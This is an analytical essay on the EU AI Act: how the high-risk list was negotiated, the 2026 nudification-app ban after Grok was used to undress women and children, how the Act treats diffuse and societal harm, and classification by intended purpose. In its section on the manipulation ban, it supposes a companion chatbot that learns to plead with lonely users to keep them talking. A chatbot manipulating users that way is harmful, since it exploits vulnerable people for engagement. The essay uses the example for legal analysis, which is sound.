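Reputation mattered in a different way in the making of the AI Act. In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, the political scientist Regine Paul (2024) used Commission documents and expert interviews to study why the Commission was so attracted to the idea of risk. She finds that risk analysis helped it create a common European market for AI with a recognisable brand. By banning a few uses on moral grounds and portraying others as tightly controlled, the Commission could present the rest of European AI as advanced and trustworthy.

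Paul's finding explains why the Commission wanted tiers better than it explains why exam scoring is in one of them. Strict rules on things the public already finds disturbing, such as face recognition, would probably do more for a trustworthy brand than rules on little-known harms. But many different lists would fit the same motive.

The effect of the negotiations is clearer in particular entries. The Council, which represents the national governments that run the police and border authorities, removed uses by those authorities from the list. Parliament, whose members depend on elections, added systems that influence voters. Both institutions may have had good reasons, and the overlap with their own interests does not prove what motivated them. Still, a list bargained over in this way is unlikely to match a ranking of AI uses by the damage they do.

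### How the list can change

The legislators knew that they were writing the list with little evidence and about a technology that was changing quickly. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It has to consider a long list of criteria, among them:

- how widely people use the system or are likely to use it
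- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern, as shown for example by reports or documented allegations
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or one group disproportionately
- whether the people affected can avoid the system or reverse its results
- how large the benefits are, and how well existing law already protects people

These criteria are broad enough to include several kinds of harm that critics say the Act ignores. A well-documented harm to very many people would rate highly on at least two of them.

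But a use must also belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. Software that screens tenants for private landlords might fit one of the areas, because the Commission could argue that housing is an essential private service. Image search fits none of them, because it is a form of general web search. Even if researchers documented every biased result for "unprofessional hairstyles", the Commission could not add image search to the list. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law.

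New entries are compared with existing ones, so the original list also sets the standard for later additions. If the legislators gave too little weight to harms that are small for each person, a new use with such harms still has to be measured against exam scoring and credit scoring, which can quickly change one person's life. Baldwin and Black warn of a similar problem in agencies, where officials look for better ways to deal with the risks they have already constructed without asking whether they constructed them well.

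Article 112 provides for a wider review. The Commission must consider once a year whether Annex III or the list of banned practices needs amending. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether Annex III needs new areas. It can only propose new areas and new bans, which must then go through the full legislative process. According to the news service MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026), the Commission missed the first deadline for reviewing the banned practices, in August 2025. A few months later, an obvious omission from that list became front-page news.

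### The ban on "nudification" apps

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude picture. The original Act did not ban them, although one called DeepNude had caused an outcry in 2019, before the White Paper. The Act's ban on manipulation protects people whose behaviour an AI system distorts, and a nudification app doesn't manipulate the woman in the picture. The main duties that applied were the transparency rules, which require the picture to carry a mark showing that AI made it but do little for a woman whose colleagues are passing it around.

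The scale and publicity of the harm changed around the turn of 2026, when users of the social media platform X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number of nude images in the thousands. Rolland-Calligaro's *Grok’s AI porn must stop* (2026), written for Renew Europe, a liberal group in the European Parliament, reports that a 14-year-old actress was among the people shown in suggestive images. Several governments blocked the platform, according to the European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the harm "very real" in an interview quoted in Jochecová's *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

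In mid-January, 57 members of Parliament from the centre-right to the far left called for a ban on AI nudification apps and asked the Commission whether the Act already prohibited them, CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy* reports. The Commission considered the conduct illegal under existing European rules and opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Not everyone thought the AI Act needed changing. The members leading the work in Parliament left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

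The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, two months before the scandal, so there was already a draft to which the ban could be added. The Omnibus was meant to simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament then added the ban to its negotiating position, which it adopted by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and the Council agreed in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

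Baldwin and Black would call this a response to a problem, because the harm was already happening, and the pressure was plainly political. They also mention a theory by the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, in which problems and solutions are sometimes matched for incidental reasons. The ban fits that theory well, because without a bill already under discussion, the members of Parliament would have had to wait for the Commission to propose one.

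The new ban also depends less on purpose than most of the Act does. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the May agreement as covering both systems intended for making such images and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it. A general image generator can therefore violate the ban even if its provider advertises it for something else. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had proposed a similar approach in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), which would judge a system by its functions, possible applications and training data as well as its objectives. The group also wanted to protect providers of open-source models who take proper precautions but whose models other people misuse.

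It is too early to judge whether the ban works. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The Brussels Times reported that, a week before the ban took effect, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

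The episode is evidence both for and against the Act's design. The legislators corrected a serious omission within about six months, so the categories can be changed. But they did it after a scandal with shocking pictures, identifiable victims and a famous company to blame. Baldwin and Black warn that regulators who pick out politically prominent issues may neglect less visible ones that could be more serious. If hiring programs slightly reduce the chances of a million applicants, there will be no pictures to publish, and most of the applicants will never know.

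### Does Black's argument apply to legislators?

Black and Baldwin (2010) studied agencies that decide where to send their inspectors. They explain that these agencies start from risks because they have more rules than they can enforce everywhere. The legislators who wrote Annex III, by contrast, were making rules. Nobody expected them to be neutral technicians, and voters can remove members of Parliament for making bad choices, so it is less surprising that a law depends on politics than that an environmental agency's risk scores do.

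The objection is right about the origin of the list, since Baldwin and Black's interviews cannot show why the Council removed crime analytics. That takes research on the AI Act itself, and the available studies mainly cover the Commission's part. Mistakes in the list are also harder to correct, because an agency can change its priorities next year, whereas adding a new area to Annex III requires Parliament and the Council to agree.

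The objection is weaker against the effects of the list. In several of Baldwin and Black's cases, the law set the categories and the agency then used them to understand risks. The four environmental silos came from statutes, and the officials who oversaw offshore drilling had the knowledge but lacked rules. National authorities will be in a similar position when the high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027. They will have registrations, technical documents and incident reports for the uses on the list, and much less information about everything else. Baldwin and Black observe that regulators often collect whatever data is easiest to get and then treat the risks in that data as the relevant ones.

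### Does it matter that the list is constructed?

Every list of risks is constructed, including the good ones. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour in towns saves lives, even though it is a political compromise and would probably be a different number if we didn't count in tens. Baldwin and Black do not oppose risk-based regulation.

The history of Annex III cannot show that the list is wrong. The consultation was poorly designed, but recruitment, for example, may still belong on the list. Parliament, the respondents and the White Paper all named it, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three probably drew on the same news stories about biased hiring software. Even with better evidence, someone would still have had to weigh very different harms against each other.

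To show that the list is wrong, a critic must identify a harm that satisfies the Article 7 criteria at least as well as the uses already listed and that no other law adequately addresses. The three drivers suggest where to look. Product safety thinking makes it easy to miss harms that no single provider causes, the limits of the EU's powers leave gaps between laws, and political pressure favours people who know they have been harmed.

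## What the Act counts as harm

Article 3 of the Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, but no article defines harm itself. The closest the Act comes to a definition is recital 5, one of the 180 numbered paragraphs that precede and explain the articles. It mentions harm to public interests and fundamental rights, and lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, whether material or immaterial.

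A broken leg, an emptied bank account and a slow loss of trust in elections would all fit this description. But recitals impose no duties. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles and can't use them to add new duties. So the question is which of these harms also appear in the articles.

| Harm listed in recital 5 | Where it reappears in the articles |
|---|---|
| Physical | Throughout, as risks to health and safety |
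| Psychological | As harm to health, and in the ban on manipulation |
| Economic | In the ban on manipulation, and as serious damage to property in the rules on incidents |
| Societal | In the aims of Article 1, in the rules on incidents (infrastructure and the environment) and in the chapter on general-purpose models |

The Act protects least against societal harm. Article 1, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended in 2026, counts democracy and the rule of law among the fundamental rights that the Act protects. Most of the articles that impose duties refer only to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers use this shorter list when they look for risks, and the Commission uses it when it considers adding a use to Annex III. The exemption in Article 6(3) likewise depends on the risk to persons. The provider of a job-application program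 must therefore look for discrimination against applicants, but no article requires it to assess how such programs affect the labour market.

Article 82 is broader. It lets a national authority order changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. An authority could use this power against some societal harms, but only if the system is on the high-risk list and already on sale.

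### Persons, groups and society

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interest suffers. If police use a face recognition system that often misidentifies people of colour, a man it misidentifies suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone in his position. Societal harm affects the interest that all citizens, including those the cameras never scan, share in living in a society that treats people equally.

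Diffuse harm is not necessarily societal harm. If 500,000 bank customers each lose £100, the harm is diffuse, but in Smuha's terms it is collective rather than societal, because it consists entirely of the customers' losses. Societal harm can also be concentrated. A manipulated election could cause a great deal of it in one day, although Smuha expects most societal harm to appear late and to come from a practice that many organisations repeat.

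It is debatable whether society has interests beyond those of its members. If judges came to rely on software they didn't understand but nobody was ever worse off as a result, it would be odd to call that harm. Smuha's distinction is still useful in practice, because the people who end up worse off may not be the defendants the software made recommendations about. An assessment that considers only those defendants will miss anyone else who is harmed.

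Smuha also explains why individual lawsuits can't be relied on to stop such practices. An applicant may never learn that a program treated her unfairly, and if she does, suing may cost more than she lost. Other people consent to a practice, such as data collection, because they like the service, even though the practice harms someone else.

In 2021 Smuha found that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act covered almost only individual harm. Legislators have since addressed some of Smuha's criticisms.

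| Smuha's criticism of the 2021 proposal | The Act now |
|---|---|
| The ban on manipulation requires physical or psychological harm | It requires significant harm of any kind, to a person or a group |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are not high-risk | Both are on the high-risk list, and some uses are banned |
| Citizens and campaign groups have no right to complain to the authorities | Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain |
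| The Commission can add high-risk uses only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Unchanged, except that Article 1 now counts democracy and the rule of law among those rights |
| The risk of a high-risk system is assessed in isolation, without cumulative or long-term effects | Largely unchanged |

The right to complain matters because a campaign group no longer has to find a victim before it can report a suspected violation to an authority. But the group must still point to a violation, so it cannot complain about a harmful system that breaks none of the Act's rules.

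### Can fundamental rights cover diffuse harm?

Defenders of the Act can reply that fundamental rights already protect more than individuals. A ban on discrimination protects whole groups, and freedom of expression benefits democracy as well as the speaker. Smuha agrees that most human rights have this societal side and mentions the Urgenda case. In that case, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights in 2019 to uphold an order that the state cut its greenhouse gas emissions, which contribute to the highly diffuse, cumulative and delayed harm of climate change.

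Smuha answers that courts usually still require proof of individual harm, so cases like Urgenda can't be a general solution. This is a serious problem for people who go to court, but less so for the AI Act, because the authorities that enforce it can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The reply therefore works better for the Act than for human rights law in general, as long as the people applying the Act read rights broadly.

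A harder objection from the sociology of risk is that it is unclear what it means to estimate a risk to a right. Few rights are absolute. A court decides whether an interference is justified by weighing it against the aim it serves, and another court may weigh the same facts differently. Yet the provider of a high-risk system has to estimate the risk to fundamental rights beforehand and reduce it to an acceptable level. The Act sets no figure for how much worse a hiring program may treat older applicants before the remaining risk is unacceptable, so technical standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, will decide much of this. The Commission has a similar difficulty when it compares a new use with those already in Annex III, because the Act contains no method for comparing, say, a risk to privacy with a risk to equality.

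Some sociologists conclude from this that the risk tiers are political rankings of values that only look like risk analysis, and that the Act is unlikely to make AI trustworthy. The first claim is convincing and fits the history of the list, but the second goes too far. Many legal standards, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, began without a numerical threshold, and courts defined them case by case. Courts have less opportunity to do this for diffuse harm, because people who have each lost very little seldom sue.

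### The ban on manipulation

The best evidence that the Act can deal with slow harm is in Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, divide it into four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
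3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" in the third condition mean that a provider can't escape the ban by declaring a harmless purpose. The European Commission applies the ban to both general-purpose chatbots and systems built for one task. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn it from its training data, or during training because people rate manipulative answers more highly. "Purposefully" therefore describes the technique and reveals little about the developer's intent.

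Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and trains it to keep conversations going. The chatbot learns to plead with users who want to log off, and one lonely man stays up an extra hour with it every night. The first condition is clearly met and the second probably is. The third is met if the pleading substantially impairs his judgement, because a minor influence does not count. The fourth is difficult to judge because one lost hour of sleep is not significant harm, but after two years he may have lost his job and most of his friends.

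Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time. The passage is about exploiting vulnerable people, the subject of the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b), but the Commission's guidelines don't confine the idea to that ban. A summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, lists cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant, along with severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected. An authority could therefore add up the man's nights and treat them as one harm.

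It is less clear whether an authority may add up small harms to many people. If a million users each lose an hour's sleep a month to a chatbot and suffer nothing worse, the mention of scale suggests that the chatbot might have done significant harm to a "group of persons". But the European Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. Adding up harm from several companies' chatbots is harder still, because there must be a plausible causal link between the harm and the techniques of the system in question. If one user divides his nights among five chatbots, each provider can blame the other four.

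The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion and, in most cases, a chatbot's accidental false statements, if the provider has warned users and taken precautions. An authority normally has to consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, though it can examine individual cases where the manipulation is highly personalised. Article 5(1)(a) does not apply without manipulation, however serious the harm, so it would not cover students who let an honest and helpful chatbot write their essays for years and never learn to write.

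The 2026 ban on nudification apps uses a different test. A provider violates it, even without intending its system to make nudified pictures, if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and it lacks adequate safeguards. Regulators don't have to prove that a picture caused significant harm, because the legislators assumed it. This makes the ban easier to enforce, since an inspector can test a system by trying to generate the pictures. Such a test would be hard to write for the companion chatbot, because no single message would be objectionable enough to ban.

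### Would a slow harm ever be reported?

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73. This will have practical effect from December 2027, when the first systems are classed as high-risk. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
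- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most of this list describes accidents, and the reporting deadlines also suit accidents. A provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. A harm that builds up over ten years has no obvious date from which to count these deadlines.

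Still, a breach of fundamental rights law is the only item with no severity threshold, so a small disadvantage spread over many people could in principle qualify. The 2-day deadline also applies to "widespread infringements", which harm the collective interests of people in several member states. The drafters evidently considered harm to large numbers of people, at least where someone breaks the law.

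Harm spread across many employers may go unnoticed. Suppose a job-application program recommends 10% of younger applicants for an interview but 9% of equally qualified applicants over 50. An employer with 200 older applicants would interview about 18 of them instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. If 500 such employers use the program, 100,000 older applicants get about 9,000 interviews instead of 10,000, which chance can't plausibly explain. Neither a single employer nor a rejected applicant can see that pattern.

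Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a template for the provider's plan, by 2 September 2027. If the template includes combining results from all of a provider's customers and comparing age groups, the provider could discover the missing thousand interviews.

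Even then, the provider might not file a report. It would have to decide that the program had broken the law, and EU law allows some differences in treatment by age if there is a good enough reason. It might argue that a program doing what it was designed to do has had no "incident". It would also be reporting itself over a harm that nobody else had noticed. A provider whose system has killed someone would find it much harder to keep quiet, because the family and the police already know about the death.

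Other slow harms will never reach this stage because the systems behind them are not high-risk. The companion chatbot and image search, including its results for "unprofessional hairstyles", would normally fall outside that category. This also affects which uses are added to Annex III, because the Commission considers reports of harm, among other things, when deciding whether to add one, and Article 73 requires incident reports only for high-risk systems. Evidence about other systems has to come from researchers, journalists, complaints and other regulators. The Commission may use this evidence, but nobody is required to provide it.

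The 2026 amendment redirects most incident reports about two kinds of high-risk system to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, which passes the information on to a national authority. These are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Union justified central supervision of platforms and search engines partly by their "potential to cause complex and large societal harms". One office with reports from every member state is more likely to notice a pattern than 27 separate authorities. But the amendment does not widen the duty to report, so the office will usually receive no reports about a platform's recommender system.

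### Impact assessments by deployers

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using certain high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to sort job applications would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same program would not.

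In its assessment, the council must describe how it will use the program, for how long and how often. It must name the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer, and explain who will oversee the program and what will happen if something goes wrong. Because the assessment covers groups and the duration of use, it gives the council more scope to record collective harm than the rules on incidents do. A careful council could write that five years of automated sorting may gradually reduce the number of older people on its staff.

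But the council assesses only its own use of the program, in line with the provider's intended purpose. It has no duty to find out what other employers use, and usually has no way to. If every large employer in the city relies on the same program, an applicant over 50 may be turned down everywhere, and each employer could still truthfully report a small effect in its own assessment.

Smuha had proposed a process closer to an environmental impact assessment. A public authority would assess a system's effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, publish the assessment before buying the system, and let anyone comment. Under Article 27, the deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority, and public bodies put a summary in the EU database. A recital encourages deployers to involve the affected groups, but the article does not require this.

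The 2026 amendment is meant to make the task easier. Deployers may now refer to, or copy from, their existing data protection assessment where it overlaps with the one the Act requires, and the AI Office must develop a questionnaire for the rest. This could lead a council to concentrate on each applicant's data and spend less time on how older applicants fare as a group. Whether that happens depends largely on the questionnaire, which could include a question about how many other employers in the area use the same program.

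The market surveillance authority is better placed than any deployer to spot a pattern across deployments. If forty councils submit assessments of the same program, the authority can compare them and see that all forty expect slightly fewer older recruits, but Article 27 does not require it to do so.

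## Classification by intended purpose

Most of the Act's duties, including incident reports and impact assessments, apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what the provider says it is for. A chatbot that marks exams and one that keeps lonely people company may be in different tiers even if they run on the same language model.

Article 6(5) requires the Commission to explain this procedure in guidelines. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, and they are still a draft as of early December. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the guidelines were due by 2 February and that the Commission took comments until 23 June. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final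 version. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them until a court disagrees.

### From a stated purpose to a tier

The provider first states what the system is for, including the context and conditions of use. Under Article 3(12), both the manual and advertisements help define this intended purpose. If the manual describes a writing assistant but the company's website shows a recruiter using it to rank applicants, ranking applicants is part of the intended purpose.

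The provider must then compare the system's intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III before putting the system on the market, when there may be no users yet. The match has to be exact, and small differences in who uses a system can change its classification. Software that looks for signs of crime may be high-risk if the police use it. In an example from the European Commission, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so its system does not fall under the law enforcement heading.

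A provider cannot avoid matching one of the Act's high-risk uses by promising that a person will make the final decision. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a hiring program can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally decides, as long as the program's output heavily influences which candidates advance.

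### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system that matches a listed use may still fall outside the high-risk tier if it meets one of four conditions. The draft guidelines give examples of each.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Proposing a substantially different solution |
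| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Reporting unusual benefit decisions for quality control | Proposing a new decision based on past ones |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. A provider can't split a hiring program into three modules, claim that each does only a small procedural task, and exempt them all. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the modules count as one system. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a listed purpose.

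A system that profiles people can't qualify for the exemption, even if those people aren't the applicants. One example in the draft is a program that checks whether a company's recruiters are departing from its usual hiring patterns. Detecting such departures could qualify under the third condition, but this program also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

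All four conditions concern how much the system influences a decision. According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of them is not assessed separately for significant risk. This makes the exemption easier to apply, but it leaves out the number of people affected.

Another of the draft's examples is a program that detects incomplete forms and returns them to applicants, which could count as a narrow procedural task. Suppose it wrongly returns 1 in 200 forms, mostly from people with foreign addresses. If two million people apply, 10,000 of them lose a few days, and the number of applications would not affect the exemption. An authority could still argue that a program with this error no longer does a purely procedural job, but it would first have to find the error.

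### Who checks the provider's answer

Providers classify their own systems. Before selling a system under the exemption, the provider must write down what the system is for, which listed use it matches, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. Nobody has to approve this document before the sale, but the provider must keep it and show it to the market surveillance authority on request.

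Under Article 80, the authority can re-examine a system that the provider has classified as not high-risk and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules, the authority can also fine it.

The responsible authority depends on who made the underlying model. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has been solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects such a company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. National authorities normally remain responsible for systems that a company builds on someone else's model.

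Providers must also register exempted systems in the EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but Parliament and the Council both restored it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The European Union explained in the amendment that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. However, it shortened the entry, so providers no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the member states where the system is available.

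The entry still names the condition the provider relies on. A campaign group could find out, for example, that the providers of thirty hiring tools claim their tools do only preparatory work. It could no longer find out why they claim this, or in which countries employers might be using the tools. An authority can demand the full reasoning, but it needs some reason to ask, and the summaries might have given it one. The draft guidelines encourage companies that buy an exempted system to check its database entry, which now contains less information.

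### Why the law starts from purpose

Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on how it describes its own AI system. The EU took this approach from its product-safety law, where it is common. The EU's regulation on medical devices, for example, defines a device's intended purpose as the use given on the label, in the instructions, in sales materials and in the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. The AI Act's definition is very similar.

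The Court of Justice applied an intended-purpose test in 2012, under an earlier medical devices law. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. Its competitor Brain Products argued that the equipment was a medical device and needed certification as one. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The Court decided that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, regardless of what the equipment can do.

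One good reason to regulate AI by intended purpose is that the rules don't depend on a particular technology. A hiring program is high-risk whether it uses a large language model or a simpler statistical model, a difference that matters little to a rejected applicant. Legislators also don't have to rewrite Annex III whenever engineers invent a new method.

Companies also learn their duties in advance. While the software firm in the earlier example is still designing its job-application program, and changes are cheap, it knows the program will be high-risk. The classification is the same in all 27 member states. If the tier depended on the harm a system turned out to cause, the firm might not learn that it should have tested for age bias until employers had already turned people away.

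Finally, most uses of AI are fairly harmless, and classification by purpose exempts them from the high-risk requirements. The same language model can rank job applicants and suggest names for a cat. If every system built on it were high-risk, the cat-naming app would need a conformity assessment too. The European Commission defends the limited list of uses on the ground that it excludes most AI systems, even within the eight areas.

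Classification by intended purpose works best for products that providers can sell only by saying what they are for. A company selling software to screen job applicants, for example, has to tell employers that the software does this, and the Act then holds the company to that stated purpose. A general chatbot can be sold without a list of uses, leaving customers to work out their own.

### One chatbot, five purposes

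Suppose a company sells the same chatbot in five versions, with different names, instructions and advertisements.

| The provider sells it for | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Marking exams | High-risk | Risk management, data checks, human oversight, conformity assessment, registration |
| Screening job applicants | High-risk | The same |
| Companionship | Transparency | Tell users that it is a machine; mark its output as AI-generated |
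| Summarising news | Transparency | The same |
| General help | Depends on how the provider describes it | At least the transparency duties |

The first two versions are easy to classify because evaluating students and selecting applicants are listed uses. Neither is likely to be exempt under Article 6(3), since both assess a particular person. Schools and employers will also have to tell students and applicants that they are using these versions.

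The list can treat very similar companion chatbots differently. Emotion recognition is high-risk only if it uses biometric data, which includes a person's voice, face and way of typing but, according to the European Commission, not the content of what they type. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice would normally be high-risk, but one that detects it in the user's messages would not be, at least for that reason. Both could use the sadness to keep the user talking for another hour. The ban on manipulation applies to both, but only if its demanding conditions are met.

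The news version has no listed use either. A website that publishes its summaries on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote them, unless a person has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility. *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (The Watcher Post, 2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on these duties aim to reduce deception and manipulation. Disclosing that AI wrote a summary does not show readers whether it is accurate.

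### When is a general chatbot high-risk?

The fifth version is the hardest to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if the provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the whole system high-risk. This applies especially where the system is capable of a listed use and people can reasonably be expected to try it.

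A provider cannot exclude a use from a system's intended purpose just by forbidding it in the terms of service. If the terms forbid marking exams but an advertisement suggests that teachers can use the system to mark essays, the exclusion fails. The provider has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

A provider that sells a general chatbot without excluding any uses would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements for exam marking, hiring, credit scoring and any other listed use the chatbot can perform. Most companies will probably write careful exclusions instead.

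Those exclusions may have little effect on how people use the chatbot. The draft calls for the provider to describe the limits, but not for the chatbot to refuse to mark an essay. The 2026 ban on nudification apps goes further because it requires safeguards.

The draft's reasoning is also open to challenge. It says that intended use and foreseeable misuse are different things, since misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Two paragraphs later, it cites the foreseeability of a high-risk use as a reason to include that use in the intended purpose. A provider could argue in court that Article 3(12) covers only the uses it specified, and that not mentioning a use doesn't specify it. The Commission could reply that describing a system as "useful for everything" specifies every use, including exams. The Commission's reading seems fairer to people affected by the system, because otherwise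 a provider could avoid the strictest duties by describing its system vaguely.

### Foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks of both intended use and such misuse.

This duty is useful for the exam-marking version. Teachers with 120 essays to mark by Monday may accept every suggested mark without reading the essays. Some may use the chatbot for a subject the provider never tested. The provider can foresee both problems and respond, for example by asking teachers to mark a sample themselves first or by blocking untested subjects.

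But Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. If the provider of the general chatbot has properly excluded exam marking, the Act's risk management duty doesn't require it to consider what happens when teachers mark exams with it anyway. Providers must manage foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems, but under the Act's own text such misuse is not normally a reason to classify a system as high-risk. The draft's treatment of loosely described general systems softens this, but it no longer applies once the provider describes the system more precisely.

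The companion version has the same gap, even if its provider knows very well that some users will treat it as a therapist.

### When the user becomes the provider

If a school marks exams with a general chatbot, the legal result depends on what the provider has said about the chatbot's uses. If the provider did not rule out high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat the chatbot as high-risk from the start. In that case, the provider should have met the requirements for high-risk systems before selling it, and the school is an ordinary deployer.

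If the provider clearly excluded exam marking, the school has changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The school would have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system. The same article applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

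The idea behind this rule is sensible. The school decided to let a chatbot influence its students' grades, and the company that made the chatbot can't supervise how every school in Europe uses it. Ideally, the school would read the rule, decide against using the chatbot for grades, and buy the exam-marking version, whose provider has already done the compliance work.

If the school goes ahead with the general version, however, it will struggle to comply, because it would have to document a system it didn't build and whose training data it has never seen. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to help. Under the 2026 amendment, this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The European Union also added fines for providers that don't comply.

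The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft's interpretation, a general chatbot stays out of the high-risk tier only if its provider has excluded the high-risk uses, and much the same statement can also release the provider from helping. The school could therefore become responsible for the system when the company that understands it has the least obligation to help.

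The exception matters less for products with a narrow purpose. If an employer adapts the news summariser to screen applicants and its provider never mentioned such changes, the provider must cooperate. The school might also try to rely on Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of systems and models used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and assistance they will give. It is unclear how this requirement fits with the exception. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

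It is also unclear when casual use amounts to a change of purpose. A head teacher who orders the whole school to mark final exams with a chatbot has surely changed its purpose. A single teacher who pastes in three essays to be marked is a harder case, especially if the school does not know. A student who asks for a mark on her own practice essay has no duties as a deployer, because she is not using the chatbot professionally.

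The Sunday evening case, in which a teacher marks essays with a chatbot, is the hardest for an authority to find. The teacher will not register as the provider of a high-risk system, and the school's records may not mention a chatbot. The chatbot company might be able to see that many users ask it to mark essays, but if it has excluded this use, the high-risk rules do not require it to look. If thousands of teachers do the same, AI exam marking could become common without the authorities knowing of any system used for it.

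### How many systems are high-risk?

Classification by purpose is supposed to let companies know their duties in advance, so they should be able to classify real products clearly. In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tested this on 106 systems used in business functions such as human resources and marketing.

| Result of appliedAI's classification | Share of the 106 systems |
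|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Not high-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The true share of high-risk systems could have been from 18% to 58%. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15% when it proposed the law. Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

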